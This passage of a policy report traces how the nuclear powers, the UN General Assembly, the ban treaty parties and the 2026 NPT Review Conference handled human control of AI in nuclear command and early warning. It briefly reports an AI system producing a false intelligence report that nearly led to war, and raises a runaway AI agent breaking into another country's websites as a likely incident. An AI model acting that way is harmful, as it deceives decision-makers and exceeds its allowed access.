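Russia coordinated more closely with China. In a joint statement on strategic stability of 8 May 2025, the two called on nuclear-weapon states to settle their concerns through equal dialogue and to avoid measures that create strategic risks, according to a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). They had the statement circulated to other governments through the Conference on Disarmament's *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025* (2025). A year later, according to the South China Morning Post, they agreed to stay in contact on nuclear arms control and criticised Trump's planned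 missile defence system, Golden Dome. Missile defence is relevant to warning because a state that expects interceptors to destroy many of its missiles has a stronger motive to fire before any are destroyed on the ground.

On 19 November 2026 Putin met Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI, early warning or command and control. It also leaves out Britain and France. Russia had wanted their weapons included in talks on warhead limits, but it may see no contradiction in discussing risk without them. The declaration has both benefits and drawbacks for the P5 process, because the three largest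 nuclear powers now have a reason to discuss risk elsewhere.

Russia has accepted that humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Its doctrine reserves the decision for the president, and its UN comment makes a human responsible for the use of force. On early warning, it is still bound by the notification duties in its 1971 agreement with the United States. It has accepted no duty concerning AI in warning or decision support, and the closest it has come is the broad phrase about human judgement in its 2026 national report.

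### China: no first use before anything else

China declared on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has ever since asked the other four powers to make the same promise, and this is usually its first demand when they propose to discuss nuclear risk. It gave them a draft treaty on mutual no first use in January 1994. In July 2024 it proposed in a working paper for the NPT Preparatory Committee that the five negotiate such a treaty or issue a joint statement.

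Only Russia has partly agreed with China on no first use. Moscow and Beijing promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and they repeated the promise in their 2001 friendship treaty. But in 1993 Russia had dropped the general no-first-use pledge it inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States, Britain and France keep the option of first use, partly to protect allies, and they point out that nobody can verify a no-first-use pledge.

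If all five states kept the no-first-use pledge that China demands, and believed one another, an officer who saw a few missiles on a screen would have good reason to suspect the equipment, as Petrov did. False alarms would still occur, but fewer people would be inclined to act on them. A state that doubted the others' pledges, however, would still want good warning.

A no-first-use pledge also depends on accurate warning if the state making the pledge is prepared to fire before impact. A country that launched in response to a false alarm would become the first user of nuclear weapons while believing it was retaliating. Chinese military writers have considered launch before impact compatible with no first use. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Science, argues that China could fire once it had confirmed an enemy launch and before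 the warheads arrived. The book is an authoritative military text but not a statement of government policy, and its argument depends on the confirmation being correct.

### Why China resists transparency

China had more than 600 warheads in 2026 and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing cites this difference to defend secrecy and to reject limits on its arsenal. A country with a small force depends on the enemy's uncertainty about where its weapons are and how many would survive an attack. Chinese officials therefore say that openness about intentions, above all a no-first-use pledge, matters more than openness about numbers.

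This reasoning is stronger for missile locations than for software. A rival that knew what China's warning satellites could not detect might exploit the gap, but it would learn little from a description of how Chinese officers check an alert. Beijing has not offered that description, probably in part because it suspects American motives. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

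The first official US–China talks on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. The two governments also held one round of arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

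### American estimates of launch on warning

In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the US Defense Department estimates that China is moving part of its nuclear force towards launch on warning, citing new missile silos, exercises and warning satellites. The department uses the Chinese term "early warning counterstrike" for a posture in which China would detect an attack and launch a counter-attack before the first enemy warhead detonates. In the December 2025 edition, it estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. It also said that Chinese infrared satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert could reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

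All of these are American estimates, and Beijing has not confirmed that it intends to fire on warning. Silos and satellites do not prove that it does, because a state can also use warning to disperse mobile launchers, put crews on alert or move its leaders to shelter. The Pentagon also has an institutional interest in describing a growing threat. But China promised in its 2015 defence white paper to improve strategic early warning and rapid reaction, and Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile-attack warning system.

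If the estimates are right, errors in Chinese warning software matter much more than they did when China planned to absorb a strike before retaliating. Su and colleagues write that fear of falling behind in AI may also push a state to adopt launch on warning, to be sure it can retaliate.

Chinese experts, like Western ones, have raised concerns about opaque systems. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who wrote in January 2025 that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled facilities such as nuclear control systems complicates decisions and could make people doubt a system's output in an emergency. Lu wrote as a scholar, but in a party-run magazine, so the subject is evidently not taboo in China.

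### China's papers on military AI and the Seoul text

China has published official views on military AI since December 2021, when it submitted a position paper on regulating it to a UN arms control conference in Geneva. The paper's list of risks, as quoted in War on the Rocks, includes "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance. A false warning of attack would be the clearest example of strategic miscalculation, but the paper's practical advice is about keeping weapon systems under human control. In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative asked major countries in particular to be prudent and responsible about military AI.

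China had also joined a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, some 60 of about 100 participating countries endorsed a document that repeated the 2022 pledge's formula on informing and executing nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China was not among them, and that the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to limit nuclear decisions to humans. Experts told GZERO that China had indicated at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control but had avoided a direct official pledge on nuclear weapons.

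China has not published a full explanation. It may have objected to the word "informing", which extends the promise to warning and intelligence. It may also have objected to signing a formula that three rivals wrote for a paper condemning its partner Russia, or to any nuclear text that leaves out no first use. Events two months later rule out a fixed objection to human control over launch.

### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

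Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. The affirmation was China's first clear public commitment to human control over nuclear use. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step and describe overall progress since 2024 as modest.

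The sentence the two presidents agreed on in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning or decision support before it. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord much more broadly, as one to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Under the Lima sentence, China or the United States could let a machine-learning classifier label a radar track as a missile, raise the alert and rank the possible responses, as long as a person then chose one. The sentence arguably also leaves out a decision to hold fire, since that is not a decision to use nuclear weapons.

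Even so, the Lima statement is better evidence of China's views than the refusal in Seoul. The difference between the two texts suggests that Beijing accepts human control at the moment of launch but is unwilling, or at least not ready, to extend it to the information behind the decision. However, China may have accepted the Lima sentence not only for its narrower scope but also because the two countries wrote it as equals, without outside authors. China's response to an offer of the words "informing and executing" in a bilateral statement would help show which reason mattered more, but there is no public record that Washington made such an offer.

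### The white paper of November 2025

China returned to the subject in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The Arms Control Association quotes its sentence on AI, which requires that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions.

This is wider than the Lima statement because it covers weapons of every kind, and firmer because it is China's own document. But it covers warning no better than the Lima statement does. Radars and programs that draft options are not weapon systems in the ordinary sense, though a government could read "relevant" broadly. The document aims to prevent unauthorised actions, meaning a weapon firing without permission, but the danger in a false alarm is a fully authorised action based on bad information.

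The sentence also does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues write that in China the term for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American term includes the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning and decisions. Two delegations could therefore agree on a sentence about "NC3" but understand it as committing them to different things.

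### Does the 2026 US–China AI dialogue cover nuclear systems?

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing Biden's AI talks at first, according to Sullivan. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos, alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. In September, before Xi's visit to the White House, American officials proposed a mechanism for reporting AI-related national security incidents.

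War on the Rocks quotes what each side published after the visit. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with a further exchange by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's account mentions continued dialogue, preventing misuse, and the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, command systems or early warning.

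The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the American side, then described the dialogue more broadly, telling an audience in November that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human judgement, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

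A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so Bessent's version of the agreement would cover it. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions.

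| Date | Record | What people must control | Nuclear weapons named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper, sentence on AI | "All relevant weapons systems" | No |
| September 2026 | Chinese account of the Trump–Xi meeting | AI in general | No |
| November 2026 | Chinese account of the Trump–Xi meeting | AI in general | No |
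| November 2026 | Bessent's spoken account | Major military operations | No |

The dialogue does not expressly cover nuclear systems on the public record, though nothing published excludes them and it may cover them in private. The only written US–China sentence on human control of nuclear use is still the one from Lima, and later statements are broader and vaguer.

The incident channel might prove more useful for warning than the statements on human control. The 1971 American–Soviet agreement seems to leave out faults inside warning computers, but a duty to report serious AI incidents could cover them. If a Chinese classifier wrongly reported an American launch and crews began to prepare missiles, China might be able to explain the preparations in a quick message before American satellites detected them and alarmed officials in Washington. War on the Rocks describes a precedent with Russia.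 In 2013 the two countries extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the US election.

This use is still hypothetical. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require companies to report incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into another country's websites. In the same report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, rather than an official of either government, raised incidents affecting nuclear command and control, which she thought should reach the leaders quickly. Military secrecy would be a further obstacle, since a company can report a runaway agent far more easily than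 an army can admit that its warning system failed.

War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, an AI system produced an intelligence report that was false and almost led Washington and Beijing into war. The article gives no further detail, so it is unclear how close the two countries came to war. If the claim is even roughly right, the error arose in decision support, which none of the texts on human control of launch would have covered.

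Two other contacts in November came closer to the subject. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* describes a meeting at which former senior American officials and Chinese counterparts discussed how to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The meeting was unofficial, but its topic is relevant because a false warning could cause a mistaken launch. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi proposed a mechanism for crisis communication among China, Russia and the United States, according to Kang. A government could use it to check whether an alarm was real. The proposal is notable because China has often been wary of hotlines, which some Chinese experts believe make the other side more willing to take risks.

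China has accepted that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it promises never to use them first. It has made no specific commitment on AI in early warning or decision support, and it declined the one multilateral text of 2024 that would have covered the information used to make that decision. Its practical commitments on warning concern advance notice of launches. It has had an agreement with Russia since 2009 to announce ballistic missile launches, and it notified Washington and several other governments before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Such notices help the other side's officers recognise a test, regardless of the software they use.

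## 2024 to 2026: votes and declarations outside the NPT

Outside the NPT and the P5 process, governments can adopt a text without everyone's consent. Summit hosts can publish a text and list the governments that endorse it, the UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, and the parties to another treaty can issue a declaration without the consent of non-parties. Between September 2024 and December 2026, governments used all three methods to adopt wording on AI in nuclear command. Each text had the support of dozens of states but not of all five powers, and none is legally binding.

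### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. It is mostly about military AI in general, but one passage repeats the 2022 pledge's wording on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, but not China or Russia.

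Endorsing the Blueprint required no new commitment from the three Western powers, which had already made the promise. Most of the other governments that endorsed it had no nuclear weapons to control. But because they supported it, a phrase from a three-power working paper became one that a Dutch or Korean diplomat could cite to Washington, London or Paris.

The word "informing" probably survived because each government could decide for itself whether to endorse the text. If the hosts had needed China's consent, they might have had to limit the passage to the decision to launch, which is all that China accepted in its joint statement with the United States two months later. However, Russia and China remained outside, which is a common complaint about such initiatives. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the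 UN secretary-general, which recorded the view that efforts outside the UN are useful but could fragment the debate and undermine more inclusive work.

The third summit took place in February 2026 instead of September 2025. Reportedly, fewer governments endorsed its text than had endorsed the Blueprint, and neither the United States nor China did. If so, the American position had changed since Seoul, which would be consistent with US votes at the United Nations in late 2025.

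### What the General Assembly's resolution asks for

In the autumn of 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It went first to the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament and vote on drafts before the full Assembly does. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3. Mexico had been consulting other governments since July. Its representative stressed that the draft would cost the UN nothing and create no new body, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

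The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
- Paragraph 2 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this principle and put it into practice, if they have not already done so. The policies should also affirm that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The states should voluntarily inform "relevant forums" of what they have done, "without prejudice to national security".
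- Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in disarmament bodies and in "meetings of parties to relevant treaties", among other places.
- Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the autumn of 2026.

The reference to treaty meetings in paragraph 3 clearly includes the NPT Review Conference, which was due the following spring. The resolution therefore gave NPT delegations a text to cite, although it could not require the conference to take up the subject.

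The resolution mentions neither early warning nor decision support, so whether paragraph 1 covers them depends on what NC3 means. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, counts systems for situational awareness, planning and decision-making as part of NC3. On that definition, paragraph 1 would cover the hypothetical radar classifier. It would also be broader than the 2022 pledge, because it applies to whole systems and not only to actions a government considers "critical". But the Chinese term for NC3 is narrower, so a Chinese official might think a warning radar falls outside the paragraph.

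The preamble comes closer to describing a false alarm. In it the Assembly worries that AI could cause "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorten the time to respond, and that flawed or misleading outputs could lead to accidental nuclear use. A wrong label on a radar track would be such an output. However, the preamble only gives reasons and makes no requests, and it gives the "decision to launch" as an example of the most sensitive stages.

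Paragraph 2 is also mainly about launch. A classifier that raises an alarm does not decide to use nuclear weapons, though one could argue that it "initiates" the process in which leaders decide. A government that wanted to keep its classifier would reject this argument, and the text does not rule out that government's position.

Some delegations had wanted attention to the earlier steps. According to Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, Mozambique warned during the committee's debate that "decision-support algorithms now permeate early-warning and command systems" and leave less time for human judgement. Mozambique thus named the two functions that the resolution leaves out. The claim is accurate if "algorithms" includes ordinary software, which has been part of the American chain for decades. If Mozambique meant modern AI, it goes further than the public evidence.

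Australia, which voted for the draft, understood it more narrowly. Its representative said that the text signalled the need for human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Acheson supported the resolution but criticized its wording because it would not necessarily rule out putting AI into nuclear command. That is correct, because paragraph 1 expressly provides for systems "that integrate artificial intelligence". Mexico could hardly have hoped that governments such as Australia's would vote for a ban, since they thought even this draft said too little about the benefits of AI.

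### How the five voted, and why

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

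Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its representative told the committee that separating the nuclear uses of AI from wider strategic stability was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such talks because the issues were so sensitive. He also called the draft premature, arguing that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to widely different readings.

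The point about definitions is fair, since the resolution defines neither term. But paragraph 3 asks states to develop common understandings, which Russia said should come first. The argument for talks among nuclear-armed states would also be stronger if there were public evidence that Russia had raised AI in the P5 process, which it chaired in 2023 and 2024.

China's reasons for abstaining are harder to establish. RSIS describes them as similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states but does not set them out. China may have avoided a vote against because it would have looked odd, since the preamble takes note of the statement by Biden and Xi on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and urges others to make similar declarations. It may have been unwilling to vote in favour because paragraph 2 asks governments to publish policies and report on them. When China explained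 its opposition to a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament at the same session, it objected to attempts to turn transparency into uniform standards and said that each country should take such measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. The request in paragraph 2 is voluntary, but it still creates an expectation.

According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the draft did not cover risks outside NC3 and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage NC3 systems and what they disclose about them. Warning times in South Asia are also very short, so the same language on human oversight would be harder for Pakistan to follow than for the United States.

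France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, gives one reason for their votes, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence the three governments repeat the 2022 pledge almost word for word.

### Why the United States opposed the text but kept its policy

The United States looks inconsistent in voting against a demand for human control while promising human control. The objection about benefits partly explains the vote, and it has some substance. The resolution's preamble mentions opportunities only in verification, transparency and accountability for nuclear disarmament. It does not recognise any benefit from AI inside nuclear command, such as clearer warning data. American officials have said that they want better warning and faster decision support, and the three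 governments may have wanted the resolution to leave room for both.

However, the objection does not fully explain a vote against the text. Australia also complained that the text was unbalanced, but voted for it. States could also register the complaint by abstaining, as China, India and Pakistan did.

A more important difference is probably who judges whether a government keeps its promise. The 2022 pledge leaves that to the three governments, whereas the resolution urges them to publish how they put human control into practice, inform other states, and work out common understandings in forums where non-nuclear-weapon states are the majority. A government can keep humans in control and still refuse to do any of this. RSIS similarly suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct.

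This explanation fits all three governments, but the United States also seems to have had a broader objection. On 1 December the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a separate resolution on military AI in general, which arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Britain and France co-sponsored the resolution, according to Bruun and colleagues, so they evidently did not oppose every UN discussion of military AI. The United States voted against it, although it had voted for a similar text a year earlier. Klare quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", and links it to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

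That warning was about the general resolution and was not Washington's stated reason for opposing the nuclear one. It still suggests that the Trump administration was unlikely to welcome any UN process on AI, whatever its position on nuclear weapons. The administration was also tired of the committee's routine. In its separate *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear resolutions, which does not discuss the AI text, the United States said that disarmament did not suffer from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and asked sponsors to bring nuclear resolutions back every two or three years instead of annually. Mexico's resolution, by contrast, put its subject on the agenda for the next year.

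The resolution's preamble attributes the phrase "informing and executing" only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States helped write it in 2022. The sponsors may have doubted whether the Trump administration still stood by it. The joint explanation of 31 October shows that it did, at least on paper. In it, the three governments, all of which voted against the resolution, reaffirmed a promise that, with the word "informing", points to warning and decision support more clearly than anything in the resolution's operative paragraphs.

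### The autumn of 2026 and the ban treaty

The General Assembly's next session opened in September 2026, a few months after the NPT Review Conference had failed. Its agenda again included general nuclear disarmament as well as AI in nuclear command. In late October the First Committee adopted Japan's yearly disarmament resolution with 150 votes in favour, 7 against and 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. The resolution refers to the failed conference and calls on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate on disarmament. The five were again divided over a nuclear text that most other governments supported. A committee majority of this size can be routine, however, as the Assembly has approved such a resolution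 from Japan for 33 years running.

A few weeks later, states with a much firmer position on nuclear weapons held the first Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The treaty, often called the ban treaty, entered into force in January 2021 and forbids its members to have nuclear weapons. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, it had 75 parties, and another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified it attended the conference, as did 46 observers.

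In the conference's declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The parties mentioned early warning explicitly, whereas the General Assembly had left it unclear a year earlier whether NC3 includes early warning.

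Even so, the declaration's demand may be narrower than its warning. According to the Associated Press, the parties call on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, which a state could do while still relying on a faulty classifier. Naming early warning as a source of danger helps governments know where to look, but it does not by itself establish what a duty officer should be able to see or reject.

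All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, including the five recognised by the NPT, so no government that could change a nuclear warning system helped write the sentence about such systems. The boycott also reflects a dispute over the ban treaty itself. In their joint explanation of October 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said that they did not regard the treaty as an effective disarmament measure, and that it neither changed their legal obligations nor contributed to customary international law. They would probably reject an early-warning norm that came from the ban treaty even if they agreed with its content. Mexico, a strong supporter of the treaty, may have had this in mind when it drafted its own resolution, which does not mention the treaty.

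Supporters of the ban treaty say that it influences the nuclear powers anyway. Melissa Parke, the president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference had already had an effect. She noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans the week before, and that France had just expanded its compensation law for test victims. The timing is suggestive, but both governments had faced pressure over test victims for decades, and such changes take a long time to prepare. Influence on compensation would also be a poor guide to influence on early warning, because victims can campaign in public with medical records and court cases, while almost nobody outside government knows how a warning system sorts the objects it tracks.

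The table compares the three texts with the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024, which the General Assembly cited.

| Text | Covers launch? | Covers warning? | Which of the five accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Yes, through "executing" | Yes, by implication, through "informing" | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | No | China, United States |
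| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Yes | Only if NC3 includes warning | None (China abstained, the others voted against) |
| Ban treaty declaration, December 2026 | Yes | Named as a source of risk | None (all five stayed away) |

Russia accepted none of the four texts, but the General Assembly was the only place it had to vote on human control in nuclear command. It opposed the resolution there but did not claim that machines should have a larger role.

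## 2026: the AI paragraph at the eleventh Review Conference

The eleventh Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. For two weeks in May, its draft final document included a paragraph on human control of nuclear weapons, which in the second week also mentioned artificial intelligence. The conference president had removed the paragraph by 21 May. The conference ended a day later without an agreed document, chiefly because the United States and Iran could not settle how to describe Iran's nuclear programme.

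All five nuclear-weapon states had by then publicly accepted some form of human control, so this should have been one of the easier subjects on the agenda.

### What the five told the other parties

The Arms Control Association quotes the American and Russian national reports of 2026 on human control and describes the French one.

In 2026 the Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop, "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Biden administration's version of October 2022 had applied only to actions "critical to" those steps. The new version drops that condition, but it also no longer requires a human for each action. For example, Washington can no longer exempt a radar classifier's labelling of one track by calling it non-critical, but it could argue that a human was in the loop because an officer briefed the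 president. It is hard to tell from the wording which promise is stricter.

Russia reported that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders (unofficial machine translation). That "field" could include warning satellites. But Russia's statement has no equivalent of "informing", so a leader could act on a false alarm without contradicting it, as with Britain's promise of political control. Moscow's choice of the word "involvement" is also a little odd, since in 2024 it opposed "forms and degree of human involvement" as a term for international agreements.

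France recalled the 2022 pledge, which includes "informing", but did so in a section headed "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use".

For China and the United Kingdom, the Arms Control Association relies on documents other than their own reports. China did submit a report, which CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, cites in a paper on the conference. The association's omission of these reports does not mean that either one leaves out human control.

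| State | Human control in the 2026 national report | Does it cover informing a decision as well as taking it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop, "in all cases" | Yes |
| France | Recalls the 2022 pledge | Yes, through the pledge |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role | No |
| United Kingdom | No public quotation found; bound by the 2022 pledge | The pledge does |
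| China | No public quotation found; the 2025 white paper promises human control of weapon systems | The white paper does not |

A drafter seeking wording that all five governments could accept would have focused on the decision to use nuclear weapons, because only the three Western governments had promised anything about the information behind that decision.

### The first draft, 6 May

The conference president, Do Hung Viet, Viet Nam's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated a complete draft on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022 nothing comparable had appeared until the last week. The draft had 91 operative paragraphs, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026), a scholar's running account of the conference. The text that failed in 2022 had 289. Viet kept to principles and avoided details that might start an argument.

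The fullest record of the drafts' wording is a pair of unsigned online comparisons, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* and marked as unverified. Several phrases in their text of the AI paragraph match independent quotations by observers and the UN's press service. The rest of the paragraph's wording is less certain.

In paragraph 61 of the first draft, Viet had the conference call for effective human control "over nuclear weapons at all times". He proposed "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among the parties to build confidence on the issue. He also asked them to work towards measures against the risks that emerging technologies pose in combination with nuclear weapons. His examples were the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces and interference in communications and in command and control, and the paragraph did not name AI.

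Forces are entangled when conventional and nuclear units share bases, satellites or communication links. If a state blinds a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and the satellite also watches for nuclear missiles, the other side may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Both of Viet's examples therefore bear on early warning, but both concern what an enemy does to a system. A cyberattack that put false missile tracks on a screen would count as interference, but a classifier that produced them by mistake would not, and neither would the faulty chip of June 1980.

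The call for control "over nuclear weapons" could cover storage, launch codes and missile handling as well as the order to fire. But like the Chinese white paper's phrase about weapon systems, it does not obviously extend to warning.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), several governments thought the draft paragraph did too little about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Many supported its sentence on human control, but several of these supporters wanted it to state that humans must always have effective control of decisions on nuclear use. The association does not name the governments.

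The day before Viet circulated his draft, four researchers held a side event on emerging technologies and nuclear risk. Their flyer, which Reaching Critical Will reprinted, listed AI together with missile defence and sensors that continuously monitor the whole globe.

### Rev.1 names AI

Viet issued a revised draft, Rev.1, on the evening of 13 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, several states had pressed for stronger and more specific language on AI in nuclear command. Viet therefore referred in paragraph 60 to the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence". Judging by the known drafts, this was the first time a president of an NPT Review Conference had named AI in a draft final document. The 2022 drafts had mentioned only new or emerging technologies.

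Viet also met the request about decisions on use, but he replaced his earlier phrase instead of adding to it. The conference would now call for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". This wording was more precise than the earlier phrase but covered less, although the governments had wanted a stronger sentence.

The new phrase appears to combine two earlier texts. "Control and involvement" is the distinctive wording of the 2022 pledge, while the object, decisions to employ nuclear weapons, is much closer to what Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in November 2024. The new phrase omits the pledge's reference to all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. If Viet or his advisers worked from the two earlier texts, they took the pledge's terms and Lima's scope, roughly as a president who needed China's consent would do.

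Rev.1's only connection to the fuller promise was a weak one, a clause Viet added in which the conference "welcomes nuclear-weapon States' statements made to this effect". The 2022 pledge was one of those statements, so a delegation could have argued later that all the parties had welcomed it, including the word "informing". A nuclear-weapon state could have replied that "to this effect" referred only to decisions on use.

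On 14 May, while delegates were discussing Rev.1, Trump and Xi met in Beijing. If they had repeated the Lima sentence, two of the five powers would have endorsed most of what Viet was proposing. On the way home, Trump told a reporter that "denuclearization" had come up, but he did not want to say anybody had committed to anything.

### Rev.2 loses command and control

Viet circulated a second revision on Sunday 17 May. Human control was now in paragraph 59, and the conference would call for its "full and effective" maintenance. The text still applied to decisions to employ nuclear weapons.

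The rest of the paragraph changed more, according to the later of the two comparisons titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. Viet removed the opening expression of concern about recent developments. He merged the discussions on human control and the work on measures against risk into a single set of discussions among the parties "with a view to agreeing measures". He also cut both examples of risk, which contained the paragraph's only reference to command and control.

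On a strict reading, the cut removed little of substance. The text still listed AI as a source of nuclear risk, and a general phrase can cover more than two examples do, including a classifier's own errors. But delegates cite the wording of earlier texts when they negotiate later ones, and after 17 May paragraph 59 had no wording on warning systems for them to cite.

Viet also added the aim of maximising the benefits of emerging technologies "to the disarmament and non-proliferation regime". This may have been meant for the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had complained in October 2025 that the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command neglected the benefits. If so, it addressed only part of their complaint, because the wording would cover software that helps inspectors search satellite images but not clearer missile warning, the benefit that American officials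 had stressed.

The neighbouring paragraph 58 had more practical value for warning. It would have the conference call on the five to agree on measures against miscalculation and accident, including the lowest feasible levels of alert, agreements on notification and data exchange, and procedures to give leaders more time to decide. These measures do not depend on whether the warning software uses AI.

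### Rev.3 and the last text

The conference debated Rev.2 in public for one day, Monday 18 May. Viet asked for comments paragraph by paragraph, beginning with the preamble. Delegates had reached only the twelfth paragraph when the afternoon session opened, according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations (2026), and by the evening they had still not finished the preamble. On Tuesday Viet moved the talks behind closed doors, without broadcasts, non-governmental groups or international organisations. The public debate had not reached paragraph 59 of Rev.2.

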